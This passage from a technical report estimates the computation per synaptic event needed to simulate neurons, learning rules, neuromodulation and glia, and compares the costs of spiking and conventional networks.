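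With 1,278 inputs and 20 memories, the hidden layer has 1,298 × 40 = 51,920 weights, and another 800 lead from it back to the memories. That makes about 53,000 parameters, which was enough to match the AUC of the seven-layer network. A second version first adds up neighbouring inputs in 45 groups, which stand for dendritic branches, and sends only the 45 totals to the hidden layer. It needed 8,104 parameters. With 15 memories and smaller branches, it had only 5,329 parameters and still reached an AUC of 0.9915.

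The table's figures are based on two FLOPs per parameter per millisecond. The LSTM, an older type of network with memory, is a baseline that Spieler and colleagues trained on the same data.

| Network imitating the layer 5 cell | Parameters | FLOPs per event at 1,000 events/s | FLOPs per event at 16,000 events/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 10 million | 20 million | 1.25 million |
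| LSTM | 266,000 | 530,000 | 33,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 110,000 | 6,600 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 11,000 | 670 |

Spieler and colleagues mention that a better implementation could lower the FLOPs further. One way is for synaptic inputs to share a decay calculation, as conductances can in a program. All the inputs in these models have the same time constant and add linearly into the hidden layer, so each hidden unit needs only one decaying total. An arriving spike then takes 30 additions in the smallest version, which has 30 hidden units. The traffic between the hidden units and the 15 memories takes 1,800 FLOPs a millisecond, and the remaining steps take perhaps 400. The total is about 2,200 FLOPs per event at the standard count, or about 170 at the 16,000 events a second that the cell received.

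The computation needed to imitate this cell has thus fallen about 9,000-fold, from 20 million FLOPs per synaptic event to 2,200, with the same required accuracy. The drop happened because the first network was inefficient, not because the neuron turned out to be simpler than it looked.

A very simple model, however, can't reach this accuracy. Spieler and colleagues also fitted an integrate-and-fire neuron to the data. It takes only a few FLOPs per event, but its AUC was 0.912. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated the silent one as more likely to contain a spike about 9% of the time, ten times as often as the better models did. Accurate predictions required between 10 and 20 memory units and a nonlinear hidden layer, but the sums within each branch could be linear, as long as each branch combined inputs that were neighbours on the real neuron's dendritic tree.

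The choice of AUC may have hidden differences between these models. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* tested how well a program could predict spike timing from the soma's voltage in a simulated hippocampal cell. Removing the contribution of dendritic sodium spikes made the predictions clearly worse by two other measures, but AUC did not distinguish the two cases because the many milliseconds without spikes dominate it. A model with two layers of simple subunits explained 96% of the variance in that cell's voltage, about as much as a deep network did. Both missed many of the small, brief voltage jumps from dendritic spikes. Those jumps make up little of the variance but strongly influence when the cell fires.

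### Human cells

Beniaguev's group has since turned to human neurons. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, released the networks behind a comparison of 12 simulated rat neurons with 12 simulated human ones. This time they kept the size of the network fixed, at three layers of 128 channels, and measured how badly it did. Their Functional Complexity Index converts the AUC to a scale on which 0 means an AUC of 0.999 and 1 means an AUC of 0.9:

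index = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The rat cells scored between 0.19 and 0.25 and the human cells between 0.31 and 0.43, so every human cell was harder to imitate than any rat cell. By AUC, the network ranked a millisecond without a spike above one with a spike about 0.3% of the time for a typical rat cell and 0.6% for a typical human one. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, an earlier account of the work, attributes the difference mainly to the larger area and different branching of human dendrites and to the number and steepness of their NMDA receptors.

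The index doesn't measure how many more FLOPs a human cell needs, because every cell got the same network. Each network's weights take up 59 megabytes at four bytes each, so it has about 15 million weights and needs about 3e10 FLOP/s, or 30 million FLOPs per event at the standard count, slightly more than the 2020 network. But every human cell reached an AUC of at least 0.9927, which would have counted as a good fit in 2020, and these networks had three layers rather than seven. All 24 simulated cells are also labeled as having passive dendrites. If so, they lacked the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in human dendrites, and real human cells could be harder to imitate.

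### Does a cell compute what its imitation computes?

Based on their seven-layer network, Beniaguev and colleagues described cortical neurons as "deep" processing units. They suggested that, under certain assumptions, the size of the network needed to imitate a neuron could serve as an index of the neuron's computational power. If that is right, a synaptic event might be equivalent to thousands or even millions of FLOPs. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), a press release about the human cells, suggests that engineers might build AI from units that are deep and powerful.

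A fitted network gives only an upper bound on the FLOPs needed to simulate a neuron, since training may miss a smaller network that would do as well. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledged this, and the ELM neuron later turned out to be such a network. The bound could fall again. It is also only weak evidence of how many FLOPs it would take to replace the neuron.

The networks also imitate a model of a neuron, as the simple dendrite models did, so a real cell could be harder to imitate. But a real cell might be easier to imitate under natural conditions, because the random spikes in the simulation may have produced combinations of inputs that seldom occur in a brain. Random release also suggests that the accuracy target was too strict. The simulated excitatory synapses all had the same strength and responded to every spike, but real synapses sometimes fail at random, so the same input would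 make a real cell fire at somewhat different times each time. A substitute whose errors were smaller than this natural variation would be as good as the original, and it might need many fewer FLOPs than one that predicts each spike to the millisecond.

The largest gap is between predicting a device's behaviour and matching its abilities. Predicting a pinball machine or a hurricane can take a great deal of computation, even though neither computes anything useful. A network large enough to predict where the ball will come out could recognise faces or translate menus if it had different weights, but the pinball machine could do neither, however its bumpers were arranged.

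Evolution and learning have had a chance to make use of a neuron's complexity, unlike a pinball machine's. But the neuron can't freely adjust most of that complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that if a cell is equivalent to a deep network, learning can change only the first layer, where the synapses are. The later layers represent the fixed physics of the dendrites. Ordinary deep networks, by contrast, get much of their power from training every layer.

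They also proposed a way to find out what the cell can do. A fitted network shows how each input affects the output, so it could help an experimenter choose inputs that make the neuron perform a useful task, such as classifying handwritten digits. The experimenter would then give those inputs to the detailed model and check whether it classifies the digits correctly.

We can estimate how many FLOPs per event such a test might give. Images in the usual set of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose the cell has to fire for one digit and stay silent for the rest, and takes a tenth of a second to respond. At 16,000 events a second, it uses 1,600 events per image. An artificial unit that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results needs 1,568 FLOPs. If the cell did no better than that unit, its performance would be equivalent to about one FLOP per event. If matching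 the cell took a network with a hidden layer of 128 units, the figure would be about 125, and both figures are far below 20 million. The values depend on the task and the time allowed, and a harder task might reveal more of the cell's abilities. But the test would at least measure what the cell achieves rather than how hard it is to predict.

Spieler and colleagues trained a single ELM neuron to add two spoken digits encoded as spikes. It did better than an LSTM with five times as many parameters. But the ELM neuron had 100 memory units and 186,000 parameters, far more than the version that matched the layer 5 cell, and the task required this extra complexity. Training also adjusted all its weights, including those that represent the dendrites. The team warns against drawing direct conclusions from such results about what real neurons can learn.

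Some evidence also suggests that a network can make up for simple units with well-organised connections. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) trained networks of ELM neurons to recognise spoken digits and hand gestures. In some networks, each neuron received related inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies. In others, it received the same number of inputs chosen at random. The organised wiring improved accuracy, but the advantage shrank as the team gave the neurons more memory units, and on the spoken digits it disappeared. Complex units and well-organised connections were therefore partly interchangeable in these networks, although the team tried only one family of artificial neurons. If the same is true of brains and the machines that might replace them, a machine could do a brain's work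 with units simpler than neurons, and would need less computation than it would take to imitate each cell.

For these reasons, the 20 million FLOPs per event in the first table is not a serious estimate of how many FLOPs a synaptic event is equivalent to. The smallest ELM neuron's 2,200 FLOPs per event is a better guide to the compute needed to simulate a quiet cell of this type, though it too is an upper bound.

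### From one neuron to a whole brain

People who hope to copy whole brains need a stricter kind of model. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. By that definition, the networks fitted to the layer 5 cell are simulations. A Hodgkin–Huxley model with many compartments is closer to an emulation because its variables correspond to physical parts of the cell.

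Modeling whole neurons is already practical for insects, at least in terms of FLOPs. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains*, puts the fruit fly's neuron count at 135,000 and argues that an emulation should include realistic dendrites. Simulating the fly's brain would take 1.6e11 FLOP/s with one Hodgkin–Huxley compartment per neuron and 1.6e13 FLOP/s with a hundred, which is a sixth of a V100's rated speed. This fits the report by Zanichelli and colleagues that a single graphics chip can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system.

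The number of chips needed to simulate a human brain depends heavily on the neuron model. If each V100 ran at its full rated speed of 1e14 FLOP/s, Izhikevich's model would need 13 of them, the single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model 1,200, the smallest ELM neuron about 2,200, and the seven-layer network 20 million. Zanichelli and colleagues say that large clusters of graphics chips have already run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, using simplified neurons.

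They also say that at the scale of mammals the main hardware limits are now memory and the connections between chips, not processing power. Storing one byte for each of 1e14 synapses, the standard count, takes 100,000 gigabytes, and a V100 has at most 32. A simulation that needed only 13 chips for its arithmetic would therefore need more than 3,000 to hold its synaptic weights. According to Carlsmith, storing the weights for Izhikevich's own brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. This saved memory but added a great deal of computation that didn't correspond to anything a synapse does.

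Nobody yet knows which row of the table a faithful emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of biological detail a central unresolved question. They expect to answer it with small animals, where researchers can record most neurons' activity and compare it with the model's. They add that current models largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons and synapses behave.

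## Learning and neuromodulation: how a synapse's settings change

The models so far keep each synapse's weight fixed or let it vary for a second or so before it returns to normal. When people learn, some weights change for hours or years, and a program that does everything a brain does has to calculate those changes too. A program that only performed familiar tasks, such as tying a shoelace, could skip most of these calculations because such tasks take little new learning.

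Estimates of the extra computation range from less than one FLOP per event to about 100,000. That spread depends much less on the learning rule itself than on how often a program has to apply the rule at each synapse and how many other parts of the neuron can learn.

### Two rules, operation by operation

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. A simple Hebbian rule is

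change in *w* = η × *x* × *y*

where *x* is the recent activity of the sending neuron, *y* is the recent activity of the receiving neuron, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. This takes two multiplications, plus one addition to change the weight, for a total of 3 FLOPs.

The rule strengthens a connection whether or not the result was any use to the animal. A three-factor rule adds a chemical signal, *m*, such as the amount of dopamine above or below its usual level:

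change in *w* = η × *x* × *y* × *m*

If η is 0.01, *x* is 0.5 and *y* is 0.8, the weight rises by 0.004 when *m* is 1, falls by 0.004 when *m* is −1, and stays the same when *m* is 0. Each update takes 4 FLOPs, or 3 if the program multiplies η by *m* once for the whole neuron. Chris Eliasmith often uses a rule of this kind in his large brain simulations, with an error signal as the third factor. He estimates in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019) that the rule takes three to five operations per synapse, but adds that the total depends on how often the updates run.

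Other rules depend on the order of the spikes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a synapse strengthens if a spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if it arrives shortly after. A program can give every neuron a trace, a number that jumps by 1 when the neuron fires and then decays, for instance with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. When the receiving neuron fires, the program raises each synapse's weight in proportion to the sending neuron's trace. That trace has fallen to 0.61 if the spike arrived 10 milliseconds earlier, and to 0.05 if it arrived 60 milliseconds earlier. When a spike arrives, the program lowers the weight in proportion to the receiving neuron's trace.

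Each of these changes takes one multiplication and one addition. Under the standard count, a synapse receives one spike a second and its neuron fires once a second, so the weight changes take 4 FLOPs per event. Computing the decay of two traces per neuron every millisecond adds another 2 FLOPs per event.

### At every spike or at every millisecond

STDP takes so little computation because the weight doesn't change between spikes. *Event-based update of synapses in voltage-based learning rules* (Stapmanns, Hahne and colleagues, 2020) explains that many other rules depend on a quantity that changes continuously, such as the receiving neuron's voltage. Those rules reproduce experimental results that ordinary STDP can't, including how the effect of paired spikes depends on how often the pairs repeat.

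The obvious program for such a rule updates every weight at every time step. Each update multiplies the sending neuron's trace by a voltage signal and adds the result to the weight, which takes 2 FLOPs. With a time step of one millisecond, this comes to 2,000 FLOPs per event at the standard count, or 2e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Three-factor rules can have the same problem. Dopamine may arrive seconds after the spikes it reinforces, so each synapse needs a record of its recent activity, which modellers call an eligibility trace. Updating the trace's decay every millisecond takes 1,000 multiplications per event, even if dopamine never arrives and the weight never changes.

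Stapmanns and colleagues avoid updating the synapses at every step by having each neuron store its recent voltages. When a spike arrives, the synapse reads the stored values and catches up. This doesn't necessarily save much arithmetic, since the synapse may still have to work through a long list, but for some rules the neuron can compress the list. For example, suppose the weight changes at a rate of *x* × *S*, where *S* is a signal in the receiving neuron and the trace *x* decays with time constant τ. The neuron can keep a single running total, *R*, by adding e^(−*t*/τ) × *S* every millisecond. Between spikes at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, the weight then changes by

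*x*(*t*₁) × e^(*t*₁/τ) × (*R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁))

Updating *R* takes 3 FLOPs per millisecond, but the neuron's 1,000 synapses share it, so the update adds only 3 FLOPs per event. Each synapse needs about 4 more when a spike arrives. This gives the same result as before with about 7 FLOPs per event instead of 2,000. A real program would also have to rescale the numbers occasionally, because the exponentials soon become very small or very large.

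Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, made a similar change to a three-factor rule called e-prop. The original version updated every synapse at every step. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and neurons firing about three times a second, a synapse goes through some 3,000 steps between spikes. Their version updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. On the first few training examples of a simple decision task, the two versions differed by little more than rounding error. Those differences later made some neurons fire in one version and not in the other, but both learned the task. The team ran the new version on networks of up to 2 million neurons.

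The amount of arithmetic probably falls by a factor of much less than 3,000, because the program still has to read through the stored history when it brings a synapse up to date. If a weight's rate of change depends on the weight itself, the program may also have to compute the steps one by one. The table compares the options at the standard count.

| Learning rule | When the program updates a synapse | FLOPs per event |
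|---|---|---|
| Three-factor rule | When a spike arrives | 3 to 5 |
| STDP | When either neuron fires | 6 |
| Voltage-based rule with a shared total | When a spike arrives | 7 |
| Sarpeshkar's allowance for learning | When a spike arrives | At least 10 |
| Eligibility trace at each synapse | Every millisecond | At least 1,000 |
| Voltage-based rule without a shared total | Every millisecond | 2,000 |

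### Learning by gradient descent

Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent. The program runs the network forwards, compares the output with the desired output, and passes the error backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that learning in the brain takes about as much computation as processing, because running backwards through a network takes about as much as running forwards (Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording* (2019)).

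The usual accounting for artificial networks gives a slightly higher figure. Each weight takes one multiply-accumulate (2 FLOPs) in the forward pass, one to pass the error back and one to compute the weight's update, so learning adds 4 FLOPs to the original 2. A network that learned from only a tenth of its inputs would add 0.4 on average.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards* (2019), Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University, compares gradient descent with perturbation methods, in which the network makes random changes and keeps those that lead to reward. Perturbation methods need less computation than gradient descent, but they take longer to find a good solution as the network gets larger. Richards doubts that the brain relies on them, because people learn many unfamiliar tasks from comparatively little experience.

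Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, meaning how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. The full version requires a table with an entry for every pair of weights. For 1e14 synapses, the table would have 1e28 entries, more than any brain could hold. Christiano told Carlsmith he found it extremely implausible that the brain does this.

Richards would allow about ten times as much computation for learning as for a basic model with one FLOP per event, though he said it could be more or less. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* (2020), Marblestone expects both three-factor rules and brain versions of gradient descent to stay within a factor of 10 or 100 of that basic model. Neuroscientists still disagree about how sophisticated the brain's learning rules are, so both estimates are guesses based on the rules people have thought of.

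### Hidden variables behind a single weight

A synapse that changes easily stores new memories well but soon loses them as later memories overwrite them, while one that resists change keeps old memories but barely records new ones. If synapses have only two strengths and switch readily between them, the number of memories a network can hold grows only with the logarithm of its number of synapses.

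Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, propose that each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synaptic weight, and learning pours liquid in or takes it out. The liquid then flows slowly between that beaker and the others, so a change that has spread along the row can still affect the weight long afterwards. If *u*ₖ is the level in beaker *k*, *C*ₖ is the beaker's size and *g*ₖ is the width of the tube to the next one, then

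rate of change of *u*ₖ = (*g*ₖ₋₁ × (*u*ₖ₋₁ − *u*ₖ) + *g*ₖ × (*u*ₖ₊₁ − *u*ₖ)) / *C*ₖ

Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube is half as wide, so each step along the row is four times slower. Benna and Fusi give the slowest timescale for *m* beakers as about 2^(2*m*+1) steps. If a new memory arrives every minute, an arbitrary rate they use for illustration, ten beakers can hold traces for about 4 years and twelve for about 64. They calculate that for 1e14 synapses this could increase memory capacity by a factor of almost 1e7 over earlier models.

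Updating one beaker takes about 5 FLOPs, so a row of twelve takes 60. A program that updated all twelve at every event would use 60 FLOPs per event, and one that updated them every millisecond would use 60,000. But the slow beakers don't need updating so often. If the program updates each one a quarter as often as the one before, the total is

5 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...) ≈ 7 FLOPs

for each update of the first beaker. If that happens at every event, the whole row adds 7 FLOPs per event. If it happens once a minute, it adds about 0.1.

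Carlsmith guesses that this kind of model takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single variable per synapse, and calls the estimate very uncertain. He mentions an artificial system from 2018 with 30 extra variables per synapse that took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Running time is a poor measure of FLOPs, however.

Real synapses could have far more than twelve variables. According to *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017), they could have as many as there are biochemical processes involved in preserving memories. That wouldn't necessarily increase the computation a substitute needs. Benna and Fusi show that a branching network of beakers can affect the weight exactly as a single row does if the tubes have the right widths, so a program could simulate the row instead.

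Some of the variables may be outside the synapse. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) suggests they could be spread over several neurons or brain areas, which would exchange information by replaying earlier activity. If so, the standard count already includes the spikes that carry the replay, so adding a separate allowance for hidden variables would count the same work twice.

The argument for hidden variables is mainly theoretical. Benna and Fusi assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that an ideal observer can read every synapse. They find that memory gets much worse if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. They suggest testing the model by strengthening and weakening a real synapse about a thousand times in random order. If the model is right, the influence of past changes should fade only with the logarithm of time.

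### Are lasting changes too rare to matter?

Physical changes to the brain's wiring are slow. Carlsmith cites a study of adult mice in which 3 to 5% of dendritic spines disappeared over two weeks and a similar share formed. If 4% of the synapses in a human brain were replaced every two weeks, about 3.3 million would be replaced each second. Even at a million FLOPs each, these replacements would take 3.3e12 FLOP/s, or 0.03 FLOPs per synaptic event. The growth of new neurons would take much less, since adults produce at most hundreds a day by most estimates.

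Changes to existing synapses are more frequent, but many depend on the cell making new proteins or on chemical reactions that take seconds. Marblestone points out that slow adjustments to a weight add little computation per millisecond, however complicated they are. The main exception, he notes, is that some three-factor rules need the synapse to set a "flag" when it is active, and deciding whether to set it could take a lot of fast computation even if the weight changes much later. STDP also depends on timing differences of a few milliseconds, although its effects can last for hours.

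The brain's energy use also suggests a low figure. In Lennie's budget for the cortex, as Carlsmith summarises it, neurons use 54% of the energy for signalling, which includes maintaining their resting voltage. Keeping glia at rest takes another 10%, which leaves 36% for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy, learning would less than double the total. But it may not be proportional, because a few molecules can change shape using hardly any energy, while simulating them can take an enormous number of operations.

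Whether a program has to simulate those molecules depends on what they do. Richards says that the dense cluster of proteins on the receiving side of a synapse could in principle add many orders of magnitude of computation. Or the cluster might exist mainly to keep one weight steady, which is hard to do with molecules that are constantly being replaced. Altering the proteins changes how the synapse learns, but that would happen in either case. If the proteins only keep a weight steady, a program doesn't need to simulate them, because computer memory can hold a number without using any FLOPs.

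*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives another example of a simulation that needs far more computation than the system it copies. A perfect imitation of the 3-megahertz Super Nintendo games console needed a 3-gigahertz PC, though good-enough imitations had run on 25-megahertz PCs. In the essay's view, one FLOP per event is plenty for the brain, and programming the brain's learning methods directly instead of simulating neurons would reduce the computation by a further factor of perhaps 100. The essay doesn't justify the factor of 100.

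### If ion channels learn too

Kording disagrees with the assumption that learning takes place only at synapses. To adjust a synapse usefully, the brain has to work out how that synapse affects the neuron's firing. He argues that the same information could guide changes to ion channels elsewhere in the cell with no extra work, so the brain probably adjusts both. A neuron has far more ion channels than synapses, and the channels affect how synaptic inputs combine.

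His high estimate treats each neuron as a three-layer network that trains itself internally. He assumes a firing rate of 10 Hz, which gives 1e15 synaptic events a second, and multiplies by 1e5 to get 1e20 multiplications a second, or 100,000 per event. He also thinks today's hardware might be enough to do everything the brain does, and says it is unclear where the truth lies between these two possibilities.

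Counting individual channels overstates the problem, because channels of the same type in the same stretch of dendrite act together, so a program can adjust them all by changing one number, their density. The detailed layer 5 cell that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated has 639 compartments and 12 kinds of channel, so it has at most 7,668 densities, six times its number of synapses. Adjusting each density once a second with a 4-FLOP rule would take about 31,000 FLOP/s, or 31 FLOPs per event at the standard count. Adjusting them every millisecond would take about 31,000 FLOPs per event. Densities seem unlikely to change that fast, since the cell has to make or move proteins to change them, but existing channels can also change their behaviour.

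Kording says that neuroscientists tend not to study changes in ion channels because they have very poor tools for measuring them. The shortage of evidence for this kind of learning is therefore only weak evidence against it. If each synapse had ten interacting variables, in the weight or the channels around it, and they changed 100 times a second, learning alone would require at least 1,000 FLOPs per event.

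### Chemicals that reach many cells

The dopamine in a three-factor rule is a neuromodulator, as are serotonin and acetylcholine. Neurons also release neuropeptides, larger molecules that spread through the fluid between cells. Neuropeptides may travel hundreds of micrometres and last for minutes, whereas neurotransmitter only has to cross a synaptic cleft about 20 nanometres wide. Nearly all neuropeptides act on receptors that work through a chain of chemical steps, so their effects begin slowly and can continue for many minutes.

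Neurons also release neuropeptides only rarely. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig that a nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release one vesicle of peptide. At one spike a second, a terminal would release a vesicle about every seven minutes. If every synapse in the brain released peptide at this rate, there would be 2.5e11 releases a second, and 100 FLOPs for each would add only 0.25 FLOPs per spike arriving at a synapse. The estimate comes from terminals in the pituitary gland, which release hormones into the blood, so the number could differ in the cortex.

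We can also put a rough upper bound on the computation by counting the cells that receive the signals. Suppose each of 1e11 neurons responds to 100 different chemical signals, and a program spends one FLOP on each signal ten times a second:

100 × 1e11 × 10 = 1e14 FLOP/s

That adds one FLOP per event. Ten updates a second is a high estimate for signals that take hundreds of milliseconds or more to act. 100 signals is probably about the right order of magnitude, since a study Carlsmith cites found dozens of separate neuropeptide networks in the cortex.

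The program also has to compute where the chemicals go. Dividing a 1.2-litre brain into cubes 100 micrometres wide gives 1.2 billion cubes. Using 10 FLOPs for each of 100 chemicals in every cube, ten times a second, would take 1.2e13 FLOP/s, or 0.12 FLOPs per event.

The bound assumes that the signals act separately and that each acts on whole neurons. Marblestone warns that neuropeptides may be so numerous, and interact in such complicated ways, that they require a lot of computation even though each is slow. The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions.

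| What the program calculates | Updates per second | FLOPs per event |
|---|---|---|
| 100 signals at each neuron | 10 | 1 |
| Every pair of 100 signals at each neuron | 1 | 5 |
| Every pair of 100 signals at each neuron | 10 | 50 |
| 100 signals at each synapse | 10 | 1,000 |

The last row would be necessary only if every synapse responded differently. A chemical that spreads over hundreds of micrometres reaches thousands of synapses at almost the same concentration. If a neuron's synapses fell into ten types according to their receptors, the program could do the calculation once for each type and use 10 FLOPs per event. Applying the result might take one more multiplication per arriving spike.

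### Large effects from a few operations

Neuromodulators strongly affect behaviour. For example, they can help make a person's heart pound and senses sharpen at a sound in the dark. The neuroscientist Eve Marder has studied their effects in a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the muscles of a crab's stomach. She found that modulators change both the strength of the synapses and the way the neurons fire, and can completely alter the circuit's rhythm. A map of the connections is therefore not enough to predict what the circuit will do.

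A model with modulators doesn't necessarily need far more computation than one without them, because changing a setting can have a large effect without taking many operations. Switching a phone's language changes almost every word on the screen, but the phone then does about as much work as before. Marblestone describes the crab circuit similarly. Different modulators put it into different states, but ordinary Hodgkin–Huxley models explain its fast activity well within any one state.

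For 30 neurons, the calculation above gives 30,000 FLOP/s for modulation. Simulating all 30 with single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley models takes 36 million FLOP/s, over a thousand times more. Even at 100 times this bound, modulation would take less than a tenth of the total computation.

Marder told Carlsmith, however, that the circuit's chemistry helps it pass smoothly from one state to another, as when an animal speeds up from a slow walk, and that most models can't reproduce these transitions. To reproduce them, a program would have to change the settings gradually instead of switching between stored ones, and let the neurons' activity affect the release of modulators in turn. This makes the model harder to build, because someone has to discover how the slow and fast processes interact, but ten updates a second should still be enough for most of the slow processes.

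### Astrocytes and electrical junctions

Astrocytes are glial cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. They respond to neurotransmitters with changes in calcium, and can affect nearby neurons by releasing chemicals. A 2019 experiment that Carlsmith cites found that astrocytes in zebrafish add up evidence that the animal's efforts are failing, then make it change its behaviour. Astrocytes can detect activity at a single synapse. Some respond about 120 milliseconds after neurons do, but many astrocyte responses take seconds.

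The brain has about as many glia as neurons, and perhaps 20 to 40% of the glia are astrocytes. If an average glial cell needed as much computation as an average neuron, the total would roughly double, as Kording suggests. The increase is probably smaller, because by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. It could be larger if astrocytes treat each synapse separately. A program that used one FLOP to compute an astrocyte's response at each of 1e14 synapses, ten times a second, would use 10 FLOPs per synaptic transmission.

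Some neurons are connected by direct electrical junctions, which are fast, work in both directions, and carry current even when neither cell fires. Eliasmith says a program can treat a junction as a connection updated at every time step. At one FLOP per millisecond, a junction would take as much computation as 1,000 ordinary synapses at one FLOP per event. One junction per neuron would therefore add one FLOP per event, and ten per neuron would add ten. Eliasmith expects junctions to add little computation because they are uncommon. Some couple neurons so tightly that modellers treat the cells as one, which saves computation.

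## FLOPs per event measured on tasks

Every estimate so far is of the FLOPs needed to reproduce what a synapse or neuron does. To estimate how many FLOPs can replace one synaptic event, we can instead take a task that can be done equally well with spikes or ordinary arithmetic, and divide the FLOPs the arithmetic uses by the synaptic events the spiking method uses.

Nobody can count the events a brain uses to perform a task, but such events are easy to count in a spiking neural network, an artificial network whose units send each other all-or-nothing spikes.

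### Counting synaptic operations

Chip designers use the term synaptic operation for one spike crossing one connection, which is the artificial counterpart of a synaptic event. *SPEAR* (2025) gets the total by multiplying the spikes each unit sends by the number of connections leaving it:

synaptic operations = sum over units of (spikes sent × outgoing connections)

In a conventional network, each unit passes on a graded number once, and every connection needs one multiply-accumulate (MAC). Wu, Chua and colleagues (2019), in *A Tandem Learning Rule for Effective Training and Rapid Inference*, count these as

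MACs = sum over units of incoming connections

If the two networks have the same layout, both formulas cover the same connections, so the ratio depends only on how many spikes each connection carries. A spiking network runs for a number of time steps, *T*, and in each step a unit either spikes or stays silent. If it spikes in a fraction *s* of the steps, each of its connections carries *T* × *s* events in place of one MAC. *Synchrony-Gated Plasticity with Dopamine Modulation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same relation. A MAC is two FLOPs, so

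FLOPs per event = 2 / (*T* × *s*)

If units average 0.1 spikes per step, a connection carries 0.8 events over 8 steps, and each event replaces 2.5 FLOPs. At the same rate, if the network needs 100 steps to reach the same answer, a connection carries 10 events, and each replaces 0.2 FLOPs.

The terminology is easy to misread. *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (2019) notes that "synaptic operation" means a whole MAC in conventional networks but a single spike at a single synapse in spiking ones, and that it may take several of these spike events to match one MAC. *SpikeLogBERT* (2026), which describes a spiking network for reading computer logs, calls direct comparison of the two kinds of network "non-trivial" because their basic operations differ. It also uses "FLOPs" to mean MACs, so its figures need doubling before they are used to calculate FLOPs per event.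 *TS-SNN* (2025) equates one conventional operation with about five spiking ones in energy use, which doesn't tell us whether five events are computationally equivalent to one MAC.

### The same pictures with and without spikes

Wu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small photographs into ten categories. Their best spiking network ran for 8 steps and got 91.0% right, compared with 91.8% for a conventional network of the same design. The spiking network used 0.32 synaptic operations for each MAC in the conventional one, which gives 6.3 FLOPs per event. A version whose units leaked voltage used 0.22, which gives 9.1 FLOPs per event, but its accuracy fell to 89.0%.

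Earlier methods of building spiking networks needed far more spikes. Wu and colleagues cite 25.6 and 3.61 synaptic operations per MAC for two of them on a similar network, or 0.08 and 0.55 FLOPs per event. FLOPs per event therefore varied about a hundredfold on one easy task, mostly because engineers learned to represent pictures with fewer spikes.

In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) matched their networks more closely, pairing each spiking network with a conventional one that had the same layout and weight precision. A spiking unit can send from 0 to *T* spikes in *T* steps, so its conventional counterpart passes on a whole number with *T* + 1 possible values, which takes 2 bits for 3 steps and 4 bits for 15. The table covers CIFAR-10, the larger ImageNet photo collection, and SST-2, a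 test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The last two columns are calculated from the team's measured spike rates and shares of non-zero values.

| Task | Steps | Accuracy, spiking | Accuracy, conventional | Events per connection | FLOPs per event, every MAC counted | FLOPs per event, zeros skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 0.16 | 12 | 1.5 |
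| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 0.68 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 78.2% | 78.3% | 1.24 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| SST-2 | 3 | 89.9% | 90.1% | 1.02 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| SST-2 | 15 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 4.55 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because a silent connection adds nothing to the spiking count, while the usual conventional count includes every multiplication by zero. In the first row, 88% of the conventional units' outputs are zeros, and skipping them lowers the value of an event from 12 FLOPs to 1.5. *NeuroBench* (2023), a set of standard tests for brain-inspired computing, reports both counts, calling the one without zeros "effective" and the full one "dense".

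Skipping zeros also caps the result at 2 FLOPs per event. In these pairs, a unit uses between 1 and *T* spikes to send a non-zero number, so between 1 and *T* events replace each remaining MAC, and an event is worth between 2/*T* and 2 FLOPs. Yan and colleagues also considered a code that sends every non-zero number as a single spike, with the number given by the step in which the spike occurs. Under that code, an event is worth 2 FLOPs regardless of the number of steps.

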